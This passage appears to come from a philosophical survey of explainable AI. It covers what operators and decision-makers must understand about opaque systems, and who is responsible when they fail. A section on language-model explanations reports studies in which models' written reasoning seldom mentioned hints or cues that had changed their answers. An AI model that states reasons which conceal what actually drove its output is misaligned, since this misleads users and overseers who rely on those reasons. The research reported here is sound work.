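Finally, a person may need less knowledge to be responsible than the argument assumes. In the disagreement, Herbert knows that such software can have hidden biases. If Alexander Guerrero is right that people can be to blame for knowingly risking a serious wrong, Herbert might be to blame for taking a risk with April's application, even if he isn't to blame for discriminating against her. Knowing that one lacks relevant information can therefore be enough for some blame, though it doesn't help Herbert decide well.

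### Reliability as a standard

The main alternative view is that an operator needs evidence that the system is reliable, not reasons for its outputs. Durán and Jongsma object that the tools people use to explain a model are themselves algorithms. A doctor who cannot follow the model usually cannot follow the explanation tool either, so an attractive heat map may give only the feeling of understanding. The warning is fair, but people can test an explanation without knowing how the tool produced it. If the tool indicates that April's postcode lowered her rank, Herbert can check by changing the postcode and running the software again.

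Durán and Jongsma would instead rely on evidence from outside the model. Developers can compare its results with known answers and experimental data, and test whether the results hold when the model's assumptions change. Users can look at the model's record of successes and failures, and experts can judge whether its results make sense. A hospital could collect all this evidence about a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, even if nobody could follow its calculations.

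Some argue that a doctor can be accountable for using an algorithmic system without being able to explain its inner workings, just as doctors are accountable for using MRI scanners they could not fully explain. The comparison shows that requiring doctors to understand a system's inner workings is too much to ask, but it is a weaker objection to requiring reasons for the system's outputs. A radiologist can look at an MRI image, notice that the patient moved, and compare the image with the patient's symptoms, but a risk score given without reasons leaves a doctor nothing to examine.

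A reliable output also leaves much of the decision open. Suppose a system correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups are putting safety first. For this choice, understanding the treatment and the patient matters more than understanding the algorithm. Durán and Jongsma also want doctors to learn the limitations of the models they use.

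Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine* argues that, even without explanations, doctors can decide how far to rely on an opaque model, share decisions with patients and remain accountable. Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* argues that if AI systems become more accurate and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to align their own verdicts with the AI's. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a doctor could in principle also be legally liable for failing to use a high-performing system that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis. However, a court would have to consider how hard the system was to adopt. Britain's National Health Service has identified 29 compliance steps for deploying AI and considers 20 of them legally necessary.

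A doctor under this kind of pressure needs to know what "high-performing" means. Durán himself warns against treating accuracy as reliability. His 2025 chapter *Beyond transparency: computational reliabilism as an externalist epistemology of algorithms* discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a common measure called AUC. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

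Durán replies that this gives nobody a good reason to believe that a person is a criminal because of their face. The difference could come from how someone collected the photographs. The figure is an AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. Durán misreads it as meaning that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly. For Durán, reliability requires sound scientific practice and expert scrutiny as well as good measurements. An operator can rarely check any of this alone, so the deployer has to check it and report the results honestly.

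### What a reliability figure hides

Even a correctly measured and honestly reported figure can mislead an operator. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, of which 50 are fraudulent. Its system flags 40 of the fraudulent applications and 95 of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

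Of 1,000 applications, the system correctly flags 40 fraudulent ones and correctly leaves 855 honest ones alone, so the bank can truthfully tell its officers that it is 89.5% accurate. But 95 of the 135 applicants it flags, about 70%, are honest. An officer who knows only the accuracy figure might wrongly conclude that a flagged applicant is probably a fraud. Accuracy is high mostly because the system leaves so many honest applications alone. A system that never flagged anybody would be right 95% of the time without catching any fraud.

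The proportion of flagged applicants who are honest also depends on how common fraud is. Suppose another bank uses the same system, and half of its 1,000 applications are fraudulent. The system still catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, so it flags 400 fraudulent and 50 honest applications. Its overall accuracy falls to 85%, yet only 11% of the people it flags are honest. An officer who moved from one bank to the other would need to treat the same flag very differently.

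An average can also hide a badly treated group. Suppose that at the first bank, 100 of the 950 honest applicants have recently moved to the country, and the system wrongly flags 50 of them but only 45 of the other 850. The system's overall accuracy is still 89.5%, even though an honest newcomer has a 50% chance of being flagged, compared with about 5% for other honest applicants.

The officer at the first bank therefore needs to know that most flags are wrong, and that flags on newcomers are especially doubtful. They can then use the system responsibly without reasons for individual flags, as long as they check each flagged application. If a check takes 15 minutes, checking all 135 flagged applications takes about 34 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000. Reasons would still help. If the system flagged someone because it couldn't find their employer in a company register, the officer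 could look up the employer in two minutes.

Individual outputs can also omit how uncertain the model is. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) explains that a typical classifier calculates a probability for each possible answer, and people then treat the most probable answer as its result. A doctor can therefore see the same result, "cancer", whether the model rated a scan 51% or 99% likely to show it. Displaying the probabilities only partly solves this, because modern neural networks for medical images tend to be overconfident, and the doctor can't tell that from the output alone.

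A system can also have a high success rate for a bad reason. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina imagines someone considering adopting an animal they have not seen. A system with a high success rate classifies its photograph as a dog. But every wolf in the system's training photographs stood in snow, and the system uses the snow to identify wolves. It could therefore classify a wolf on a lawn as a dog, and the person could bring the wolf home to their family. Babushkina concludes that responsible decision-makers are obliged to evaluate their reasons for believing an output, not just wait to see who is to blame if it turns out wrong.

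The person adopting the animal does not need to be the one who discovers that the system relies on snow. They would be safe if the developer had found the fault and warned them not to trust the system with photographs taken elsewhere. But somebody had to investigate what the system relied on before the developer could give that warning. Knowing where a system fails is therefore enough for the operator only if other people have investigated why it fails.

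### True outputs without knowledge

In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) consider a doctor who uses a reliable but opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. They argue that even if the doctor's resulting belief is true, it is not knowledge, because the doctor is lucky that it is true.

The argument relies on what philosophers call a safety condition. Roughly, a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. Someone who reads a stopped clock at the moment it happens to be right has a true belief, but the same method would have given them a false one a minute later. Schmidt and colleagues apply a version of this condition based on the doctor's perspective. The system could be malfunctioning in this case, the doctor has no way to check, and a mistake would be very serious. From the doctor's perspective,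 the belief could therefore easily be false, despite evidence that the system generally works well.

A defender of reliability could object that the same argument would rule out learning from blood tests. Doctors seem to learn from them, even though laboratories make mistakes and few doctors can follow how a machine analyses blood. The best answer is probably that a doctor can check a surprising result by repeating the test on another machine or comparing the result with the patient's symptoms. On this view, the problem arises when a person can neither follow how an output was produced nor check it, and a hospital could reduce the problem by providing a second test.

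It is also unclear how much the loss of knowledge matters for responsibility. Dorfman was to blame for poisoning his wife although he did not know that the powder was arsenic. People often have to act on probabilities, and a doctor may be right to recommend treatment because the cancer will probably return. But the doctor should not present the prediction to the patient as knowledge. Schmidt and colleagues' argument is therefore a better guide to how confident doctors should sound than to whether they may use the system.

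Reasons could help doctors check an output. *Critical Engagement* compares a transparent model to a human colleague whose reasons a doctor can assess, and argues that doctors who assess these reasons will improve their own judgments. This comparison can mislead users of language models, which can give fluent reasons for anything they recommend. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes AI systems that take the correct action but explain it incorrectly, and treats such success as luck, like reading the right time from a stopped clock.

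Suppose Herbert asks a language model to rank his applicants, and it puts April low because she has "limited leadership experience". He can check this claim against her application and should ignore it if it is false. If it is true, it may be a good reason to reject her, as defenders of justifiable AI would point out, but it does not show that the model relied on her experience and not on her name. To find out, he would have to change the name, rerun the ranking several times, and see whether her position moved.

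### What decision-makers owe to April

Besides making Herbert responsible or helping him decide well, understanding may be something he owes to April. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) argue that people who make important decisions about others, such as whether to grant a loan or parole, owe them proper consideration. They also argue that an opaque system can lead decision-makers to violate this duty, which is a weighty reason against using one.

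The duty has an epistemic part, which concerns evidence, and a practical part, which concerns how to act on it. *What we owe to decision-subjects* discusses problems with evidence, such as inaccuracy, ignoring available evidence, and using morally inadmissible evidence. In April's case, the ranking may be wrong, leave out a reference that Herbert has in front of him, or count her race. If Herbert can't find out what the ranking is based on, he can't tell whether he is giving April the consideration he owes her.

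According to Baum and colleagues, Herbert is excused because he didn't know about the bias. But if he also has a duty of consideration, April can still have a complaint, because nobody considered her application properly. She might have that complaint even if the ranking was correct. A company that deliberately kept its managers uninformed would protect them from blame only by wronging its applicants.

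The duty does not determine how much Herbert personally has to understand. A company could do some of the considering when it designs the system, by choosing admissible evidence, testing the results for different groups and deciding what should follow from a low rank. Herbert would then have to look mainly for what the company could not anticipate, such as a gap in April's employment while she cared for a sick parent. The duty is also not absolute. If an opaque system found many more treatable cancers than any alternative, patients would have good reason to accept less consideration of their individual scans.

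In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that someone who receives a life sentence, or is refused life-saving treatment, deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what this means for their particular life and tells them personally. Susienka thinks something is missing without this, even if human experts would agree that an AI system's decision was correct. Technical knowledge isn't enough, since a judge could know every weight in a model and still not appreciate what a sentence means for the defendant. The argument concerns high-stakes decisions by people with special obligations, such as judges and doctors, so it has less force for an ordinary loan. It also allows them to use software, provided they take the decision seriously as their own.

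### Stakes, time and the power to check

No single threshold of understanding fits all these cases. A viewer acting on a film recommendation needs to understand little more than that it may be bad, because they can stop watching. Baum and colleagues accept that the stakes are too low to justify the effort of making somebody responsible for each recommendation.

When the stakes are high but there is no time to examine an output, operators have to learn about the system in advance. Someone answering emergency calls cannot study the reasons for a cardiac arrest alert, but can know before the shift starts how often the software misses a cardiac arrest and which callers it tends to misinterpret. Baum and colleagues also allow that a self-driving car may have to act without a human decision if it is clearly safer than a human driver and there is no time to explain and hand over control.

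AI agents carry out long series of actions on their own, which can leave people little time to review each one even when no single action is urgent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose agent sorts messages, drafts replies and declines requests dozens of times an hour. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while reviewing only overall patterns could reveal a harm too late. The paper proposes that she set rules beforehand, including when the agent must refer something to her, and inspect its records afterwards to improve the rules. Rather than understand every reply, she would need to know how the agent could follow her instructions and still miss their point, for example by answering a journalist promptly and politely with a colleague's unpublished results.

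When an operator has time, how much they must understand depends mostly on whether they can check an output by other means. A bank officer who can verify a flagged applicant's payslips needs to know the system's error rates but not its reasons, because the decision will rest on the payslips. A doctor who can order a biopsy is in a similar position. Suppose an opaque system misses 30 of 1,000 tumours and an explainable one misses 80. Choosing the explainable system would leave 50 more patients undiagnosed, and biopsies can catch many of the false alarms.

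Herbert has no test like a biopsy to check the software's ranking. Nobody will find out how well April would have done the job, a mistake could deprive her of a career, and he has days to decide. Operators most need to know the reasons for an output in cases like this. If the software cannot supply them, or nobody can test whether they are accurate, Herbert should assess the applicants himself and give the ranking little or no weight. A parole board with an opaque prediction is in much the same position, since a prisoner who stays in prison has no chance to prove the prediction wrong.

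Operators who know the reasons for a system's outputs can also help improve it. Buijsman notes that people outside AI typically use explanations to make sure they change the right part of a decision-making process. An officer who reports that the model counted a student's scholarship as debt tells the bank what to fix, rather than just giving it a single example of a wrong refusal.

Operators also need the power to act on what they understand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists control and sustained motivation alongside understanding as requirements for effective oversight. *Don't blame me* (2026) says organisations should tell the people who oversee a system where their responsibility ends, so that they do not become scapegoats. Even a good explanation is of little use to someone who has no time to read it or who needs a manager's permission to disagree with the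 output. An officer who has to clear 200 applications in an eight-hour day, for example, has less than two and a half minutes for each.

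## What explanations achieve in experiments

Researchers have tested whether explanations help people, but they have measured different things. Some ask people how well informed or confident they feel. Others check whether people can predict what a system will do, or count how often they decide correctly. Someone can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so people who find an explanation clear may still predict the system poorly or make wrong decisions.

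### Explaining a job-seeker's score

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, explained a system for assessing job-seekers to 30 people, few of whom knew much about algorithms. Austria's employment agency briefly piloted the system in 2018 but never used it regularly. It predicts whether a job-seeker's chances of finding work are high, medium or low, using facts such as age, gender, education and, for women only, caring duties. An employee then confirms or corrects the result. People rated high get less support, and the agency refers people rated low elsewhere.

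Ten participants read a text explanation, ten heard it from a researcher, whom they could ask questions at any point, and ten clicked through an interactive version. All three versions followed a fictional job-seeker, Hannah, through the same flowchart. Afterwards, participants estimated the chances of three other job-seekers and judged whether the decisions about them were fair. They also had to explain in their own words how the algorithm would treat a new case, and why it ranked a man without caring duties above a similar woman who had them.

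The researchers looked for six signs of understanding from education research, such as applying an idea to a new case or seeing it from someone else's perspective. Nobody showed all six, though several people combined up to four in a single answer. Everyone could say whether a decision seemed fair, but some could give hardly any reasons. One car mechanic, who had read the text version, could not explain the formula and called a classification fair "because I was of the same opinion", a view he could have reached without any explanation.

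Participants who read the text had more trouble understanding the system than the other two groups. Those who talked with the researcher said more and related the system more often to their own lives. The format may be the reason, but job-seekers tended to give more personal answers anyway, and three of the participants listed as job-seeking were in the conversation group while none were in the text group. The study had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show how much any version improved understanding, and it reports no effect sizes. It does show that people can receive a full account of a system and still be unable to use it.

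Explanations can also change how people respond to a decision. According to the ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, explaining how the AI worked increased people's trust in AI-assisted court rulings and made them less inclined to appeal against unfavourable ones. That is good if the rulings were correct but harmful if they were wrong. To test whether an explanation helps people contest decisions, an experiment would have to include some wrong rulings and check whether people still wanted to appeal against them.

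### Splitting a score into contributions

Many experiments with operators use feature attribution, which divides an output among its inputs by comparing a person with a baseline, such as the average applicant. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns 50 thousand, spends 25% of it on debts and has 0.5 missed payments, which gives a score of 605. The refused applicant's score of 550 is 55 points lower, and the formula shows how much each input contributed to that difference.

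| | Average applicant | Refused applicant | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 50 | 40 | +2 | −20 |
| Debt payments (% of income) | 25 | 30 | −3 | −15 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 1 | −40 | −20 |
| Score | 605 | 550 | | −55 |

The choice of baseline can change how factors rank in importance. Someone with no income, debts or missed payments scores 600. Compared with that person, the applicant gains 80 points for income and loses 90 for debts and 40 for the missed payment, so debts are the biggest problem. Compared with the average applicant, debts are the smallest problem, because this applicant's debts are only slightly above average. Both calculations are correct, but if the bank doesn't name its baseline, the applicant has to guess what "your debts lowered your score by 15 points" means.

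Attribution is harder when inputs interact. Suppose the bank deducts another 30 points from anyone who has both a missed payment and debt payments above 28% of income. The refused applicant now scores 520. One can calculate each fact's contribution by starting with the average applicant and changing one fact at a time. But the extra deduction appears only once both the debts and the missed payment have changed, so whichever of the two changes last seems to have caused it.

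Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, solve this by averaging over every possible order. Each of the two inputs gets half of the extra deduction, so the contributions are −20 for income, −30 for debts and −35 for the missed payment, which add up to −85. The general formula for an input i, when there are d inputs, is:

contribution of i = sum over all sets S of other inputs of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

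Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the baseline. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before i does. An exact calculation generally needs an output for every combination of inputs. Three inputs have 8 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so the popular tool SHAP usually estimates the values. SHAP can calculate them exactly for models built from decision trees.

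Other tools have their own weaknesses. LIME fits a simple model to randomly sampled cases near the applicant's, so its explanation can depend on the random seed, the number that starts the sampling (*TRACE*, 2026). A bank that ran LIME twice could give an applicant two different explanations for the same refusal. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that SHAP's scores can mislead because of how the tool defines v, and proposes a corrected definition. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods and found that none was best in all conditions. It warns that a plausible but inaccurate attribution can harm someone who relies on it to contest a decision.

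Even a perfect attribution shows only what moved the score, not whether the weights are right. Suppose a missed payment is such weak evidence of default that the bank should deduct 20 points for it instead of the current 40. The table would still list −20 for the missed payment, because it is calculated from the 40-point deduction. With the right weight it would list −10, but the applicant has no way of knowing that.

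An attribution can reveal a false entry. One applicant, whose file contains a stranger's missed payment, earns 50 thousand, spends 20% of it on debts and scores 600. In a comparison with the average applicant, income adds nothing to the score, debts add 15 points and the missed payment subtracts 20, so the false entry is the only factor that lowers this applicant's score.

### Whether operators catch more errors

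Explanations may help operators less than designers had hoped. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) describes experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either few or many facts about each apartment, and its workings were either visible or hidden. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow it more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

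In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school entrance exam, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. Following a system when one should not is called over-reliance.

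Explanations can make people's decisions more accurate overall while people catch fewer of the system's errors. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, an officer accepts 64 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, and so decides 74 cases correctly. With explanations, the officer accepts 72 of the right answers but rejects only 6 of the wrong ones. The officer now decides 78 cases correctly but is less useful as a check on the system.

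In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, which included credit records and real financial transactions. For each case, participants saw a model's score, either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, shown as a bar chart and short written reasons. They then decided whether the case was risky and reported how confident they were.

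None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds with no explanation, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Three versions clearly raised confidence, multiplying the odds of strong confidence by about 1.5 to 1.6. If 40% of decisions would otherwise have been made with strong confidence, the largest of these effects would raise that to about 51%. Officers who are more confident but no more accurate may be less willing to look at a case again.

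The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit. With the best-performing explanation, the odds of a correct decision could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7 times the odds without an explanation. Participants also found this explanation the clearest, but standard technical measures of an explanation's quality did not predict how clear people would find it. The only factor clearly linked to participants' accuracy was the model's own error. They made wrong decisions more often when the model's score was further off, perhaps because they followed the model or because those cases were hard for both them and the model.

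Larger samples show the same pattern. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined results from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. Among 4,589 participants, those who had AI advice with explanations did better than those who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations (a unit based on how much individual results vary), so a typical person with help outperformed about 70% of people without it. Among 7,706 participants, those with explained advice did only 0.09 standard deviations better than those with unexplained advice, so most of the benefit came from the advice itself. At that difference, a typical person with explanations outperformed about 54% of people who had advice without them.

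Even the effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, explanations by similar examples 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

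The meta-analysis covers accuracy on classification tasks, so it doesn't show whether explanations help people learn over months or help an applicant contest a refusal. The effects also vary around its average. Haag suggests that an explanation works best when its form fits the task, and cites an experiment with medical images in which explanations of why a model reached its answer took less effort to use and led to better results than some other kinds. A bank would have to test its explanations on its own officers, with some deliberately wrong scores among the cases, to learn whether the explanations help them catch more errors.

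### What would show that a decision is wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain why attributions are of limited use to someone contesting a decision. In one example, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. The applicant finds this absurd and suspects a mistake. The paper proves that even if the applicant's intuition is correct, this conflict shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere among similar cases. The model may be wrong about people who earn 42 thousand and still be right about this applicant, who earns 40 thousand.

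The same problem affects counterfactual explanations. It also affects anchors, which are conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same answer for similar cases. The intuitions can also be wrong. People expect near-identical applicants to get the same decision, but a bank can have a good legal reason to lend to an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old. They also expect a higher income to help, but a very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

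Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can show a decision is wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. One is false data, such as a stranger's missed payment recorded in an applicant's file, if correcting it would change the result. To find this out, applicants need to see their data and test a limited number of alternatives on the model. Another is evidence the model did not use, such as earlier drafts of an essay that software flags for cheating.

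The third is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make some choices arbitrarily, such as the random starting point for training. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models that differ only in such choices, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong about this person, and the bank has no good reason to trust the one it happened to choose. Agreement would be less informative, because 100 models trained on the same biased records could all make the same mistake.

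These results are mathematical, so an experiment is needed to show whether applicants given such evidence win more disputes. The evidence is still promising because each kind is about the applicant's own case, but it does not help someone who thinks the bank's standards are wrong.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) argues that people need a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. In Górski's example, an applicant is told that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. This may describe the model accurately, but it does not show whether the bank was allowed to use age that way. Górski calls complying through such explanations a "regulatory fiction". The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their finances, so a justification would have to connect age to that standard.

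Górski relies on legal analysis and experience of building such systems rather than a controlled comparison of justifications with attributions, so it remains to be shown that applicants would understand the justifications better. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic work meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so.

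### Explanations written by language models

SHAP's output is hard to read without some knowledge of statistics, so developers have begun using language models to turn it into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) notes that earlier studies judged these texts by people's ratings, comprehension questions or automated grading, but did not test whether the texts helped anyone make a decision. It describes the texts as trust heuristics, or shortcuts for deciding whether to believe a system, rather than decision aids.

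In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 participants answered factual questions with help from a language model. They relied more on the model's answers when these came with explanations, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An officer may therefore gain more from a link to the applicant's payslip than from another paragraph of reasoning.

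Language models can also state reasons for their own answers, and researchers can test whether those reasons are complete. They add a cue that should not matter, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model mentions the cue. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used cues such as a user's suggested answer, or a set of examples in which the right answer was always option A. Such cues lowered the accuracy of two early models by up to 36 percentage points, but the models almost never mentioned the cues in their stated reasoning.

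Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out something decisive. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two such models hints about the answer. Among the cases where a model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it on average 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The written reasoning may still have played a part in the answers, but an officer who finds no mention of nationality in a model's reasoning cannot conclude that nationality made no difference.

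### Explanations added afterwards

Babic and Cohen object to adding explanations to an opaque model after it has made its prediction. They compare this to a bait and switch, because the applicant asks about the complex model that made the decision and gets a description of a simple one that imitates it. The explanation can be wrong about the decision when the two models disagree, and if they always agreed, the bank could use the simple model instead.

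Babic and Cohen add that explanations from methods like LIME, which approximate a complex model with a simple one, are neither unique nor sincere. To use LIME, someone has to choose which cases are similar enough, how to measure disagreement between the two models and how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Mathematics does not determine these choices, and different ones can produce different explanations of the same decision. The explanations are insincere because the simple model played no part in the decision. Babic and Cohen would prefer banks to use a model that people can understand from the start, and to be open about any accuracy lost.

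In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) similarly objects that explaining an opaque model is like translating from a language nobody else knows, because no one can compare the translation with the original. Robbins accepts that explanations can still suggest ideas for research. If a tool indicates that a skin cancer model relies on an unexpected feature of moles, doctors can investigate whether that feature matters, even if the tool described the model imperfectly.

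The best reply to Babic and Cohen is that an explanation produced after a decision can still be true. An engineer who examines a collapsed bridge and discovers which bolt failed has explained the collapse. People can also check an explanation by changing an input and running the model again, as Herbert could with April's postcode. When inputs interact, one test is not enough, but people can test several combinations. Shapley values do not have to rely on an imitation of the model, since they can be calculated exactly from the original model's outputs.

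The objection about uniqueness is harder to rebut, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. Each answer is true, so a bank could pick the baseline that makes its decision look best. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists manipulation among SHAP's weaknesses and "fairwashing", making an unfair system look fair, among LIME's. A bank could reduce this risk by fixing its method and baseline before it sees any applications, and publishing them.

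Górski's paper suggests a different reply, based on the philosophical distinction between discovering a conclusion and justifying it. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that a good reason is good no matter when someone thinks of it. Anyone who defends giving the applicant a justification on these grounds must accept Babic and Cohen's point that the justification does not describe what the model did. A bank that sends one should therefore not introduce it with "we refused your application because".

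## Responsibility without understanding

A bank can refuse a reliable applicant because of a model's score even though everyone involved did their job. Suppose the developer tested the model before selling it, the bank studied the results, and the loan officer had no reason to doubt the score. The applicant has still been denied a loan they should have got, and may want to know who is responsible.

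### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when machines learn, the answer may be nobody. The argument goes roughly like this, with the fourth step added because most of the later debate assumes it:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
2. A machine that learns during use changes its behaviour in ways that its manufacturer cannot predict, even in principle.
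3. The operator cannot predict these changes either.
4. The machine itself cannot be morally responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for the harm these changes cause.
6. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

A later book chapter, *From coder to creator* (2009), strengthens the third step by arguing that people cannot supervise machines that sense more than they do, think faster and forget nothing. On the fourth step, Porter and colleagues report that most philosophers think machines lack something that moral agency requires, such as consciousness, understanding or reasons of their own.

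The second step applies best to machines that keep learning during use. Many credit models are instead trained once and follow the same rule until the next update, so a bank can test them on thousands of past applications. The first step is too strict if it requires people to foresee each output. A bank can foresee that its model will refuse some reliable applicants, even if the bank doesn't know which ones. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Matthias suggests. It arises when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred, or when people foresaw it and took every reasonable precaution.

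Baum and colleagues give two reasons to close the responsibility gap. First, people who expect blame for bad decisions have an incentive to take care. Second, unlike a natural disaster, the biased software that harmed April by ranking her job application low was built and used by people, so it seems she should be able to demand an apology from one of them.

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) accepts that such gaps exist but denies that AI makes matters worse in a new or significant way. Gogoshin argues that practices of blame and punishment were already flawed and often harmful, and that the people and agendas behind AI deserve more attention than its opacity. This weakens the case for finding someone to punish, but April still needs somebody to admit the mistake and correct it.

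### When somebody is at fault for not knowing

One answer to Matthias is that people may be to blame for their ignorance. Suppose a supplier recommends testing a credit model for bias against foreign-born applicants, and a bank manager cancels the test to meet a launch date. The model later refuses a reliable foreign-born applicant. The manager did not know about the bias, but knew that the test was meant to detect such bias. The same reasoning applies to a manager who ignores repeated complaints, or who buys an opaque model without asking whether a readable one would predict as well.

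Baum and colleagues describe several situations with no such earlier fault. Developers often cannot test for bias against a group because their data does not record who belongs to it. A model can treat women worse in ways that its overall statistics do not show. Even a thoroughly tested system can fail when a person's characteristics combine in an unusual way.

Tracing responsibility is hardest when the best available system still makes mistakes. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 reliable applicants, officers working alone would wrongly refuse 80, the second-best model 50, and the best model 20. But 12 of those 20 are foreign-born women who run their own businesses, a small group that the best model wrongly refuses unusually often. If nobody can build a better model, the developer and the bank seem to have done nothing wrong in choosing this one. Baum and colleagues conclude that nobody is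 then indirectly responsible for the 12 refusals, although it would be desirable for someone to be.

Choosing its model well does not excuse everything the bank does afterwards. Suppose an appeals process would catch 15 of the 20 mistakes at a reasonable cost. A bank that offers no appeals is at fault for those 15, and only the other five fall into the responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues also allow that the law could make somebody pay without being at fault, as when the registered keeper of a car is liable for the damage it does. Such a rule would compensate the five applicants, but it would not make anybody blameworthy.

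### Many hands and divided knowledge

Even when someone is at fault, it can be hard to find out who, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) lists the candidates for responsibility: the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person using the car, the pedestrian, and the state that regulated the testing. The paper adds a problem of "many things", because harm can also come from a faulty sensor, or from two components that work separately but not together. Some of the software may be years old, and the people who wrote it may be impossible to trace.

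Knowledge is divided in the same way. Suppose a developer knows that its model is unreliable for people with less than two years of credit history, but doesn't know who will use it. The bank knows that a fifth of its applicants recently arrived from abroad, but doesn't know about the model's weakness. The loan officer sees some odd refusals of newcomers and assumes each is an isolated case. Anyone who knew all three things could have predicted the harm, but nobody knew all of them.

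In this example the developer is the most plausible person to blame, because one sentence in the instructions would have been enough. If the instructions did contain that sentence and the bank never passed it on, the bank is at fault instead. Baum and colleagues also warn that even when somebody is responsible, a company can use the number of people involved to excuse itself.

### Kiener's abundance of responsibility

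Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the problem with AI is too much responsibility, not too little, using "responsibility" to mean answerability rather than blame. In Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did not foresee it or do anything wrong.

Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child despite taking every precaution. It would still be callous to tell the child's parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. They can ask him to explain what happened and to assure them that he took care. Kiener bases this on John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to do the next best thing, such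 as taking them tomorrow. The driver failed to keep pedestrians safe, and the next best thing for him includes answering to the child's parents.

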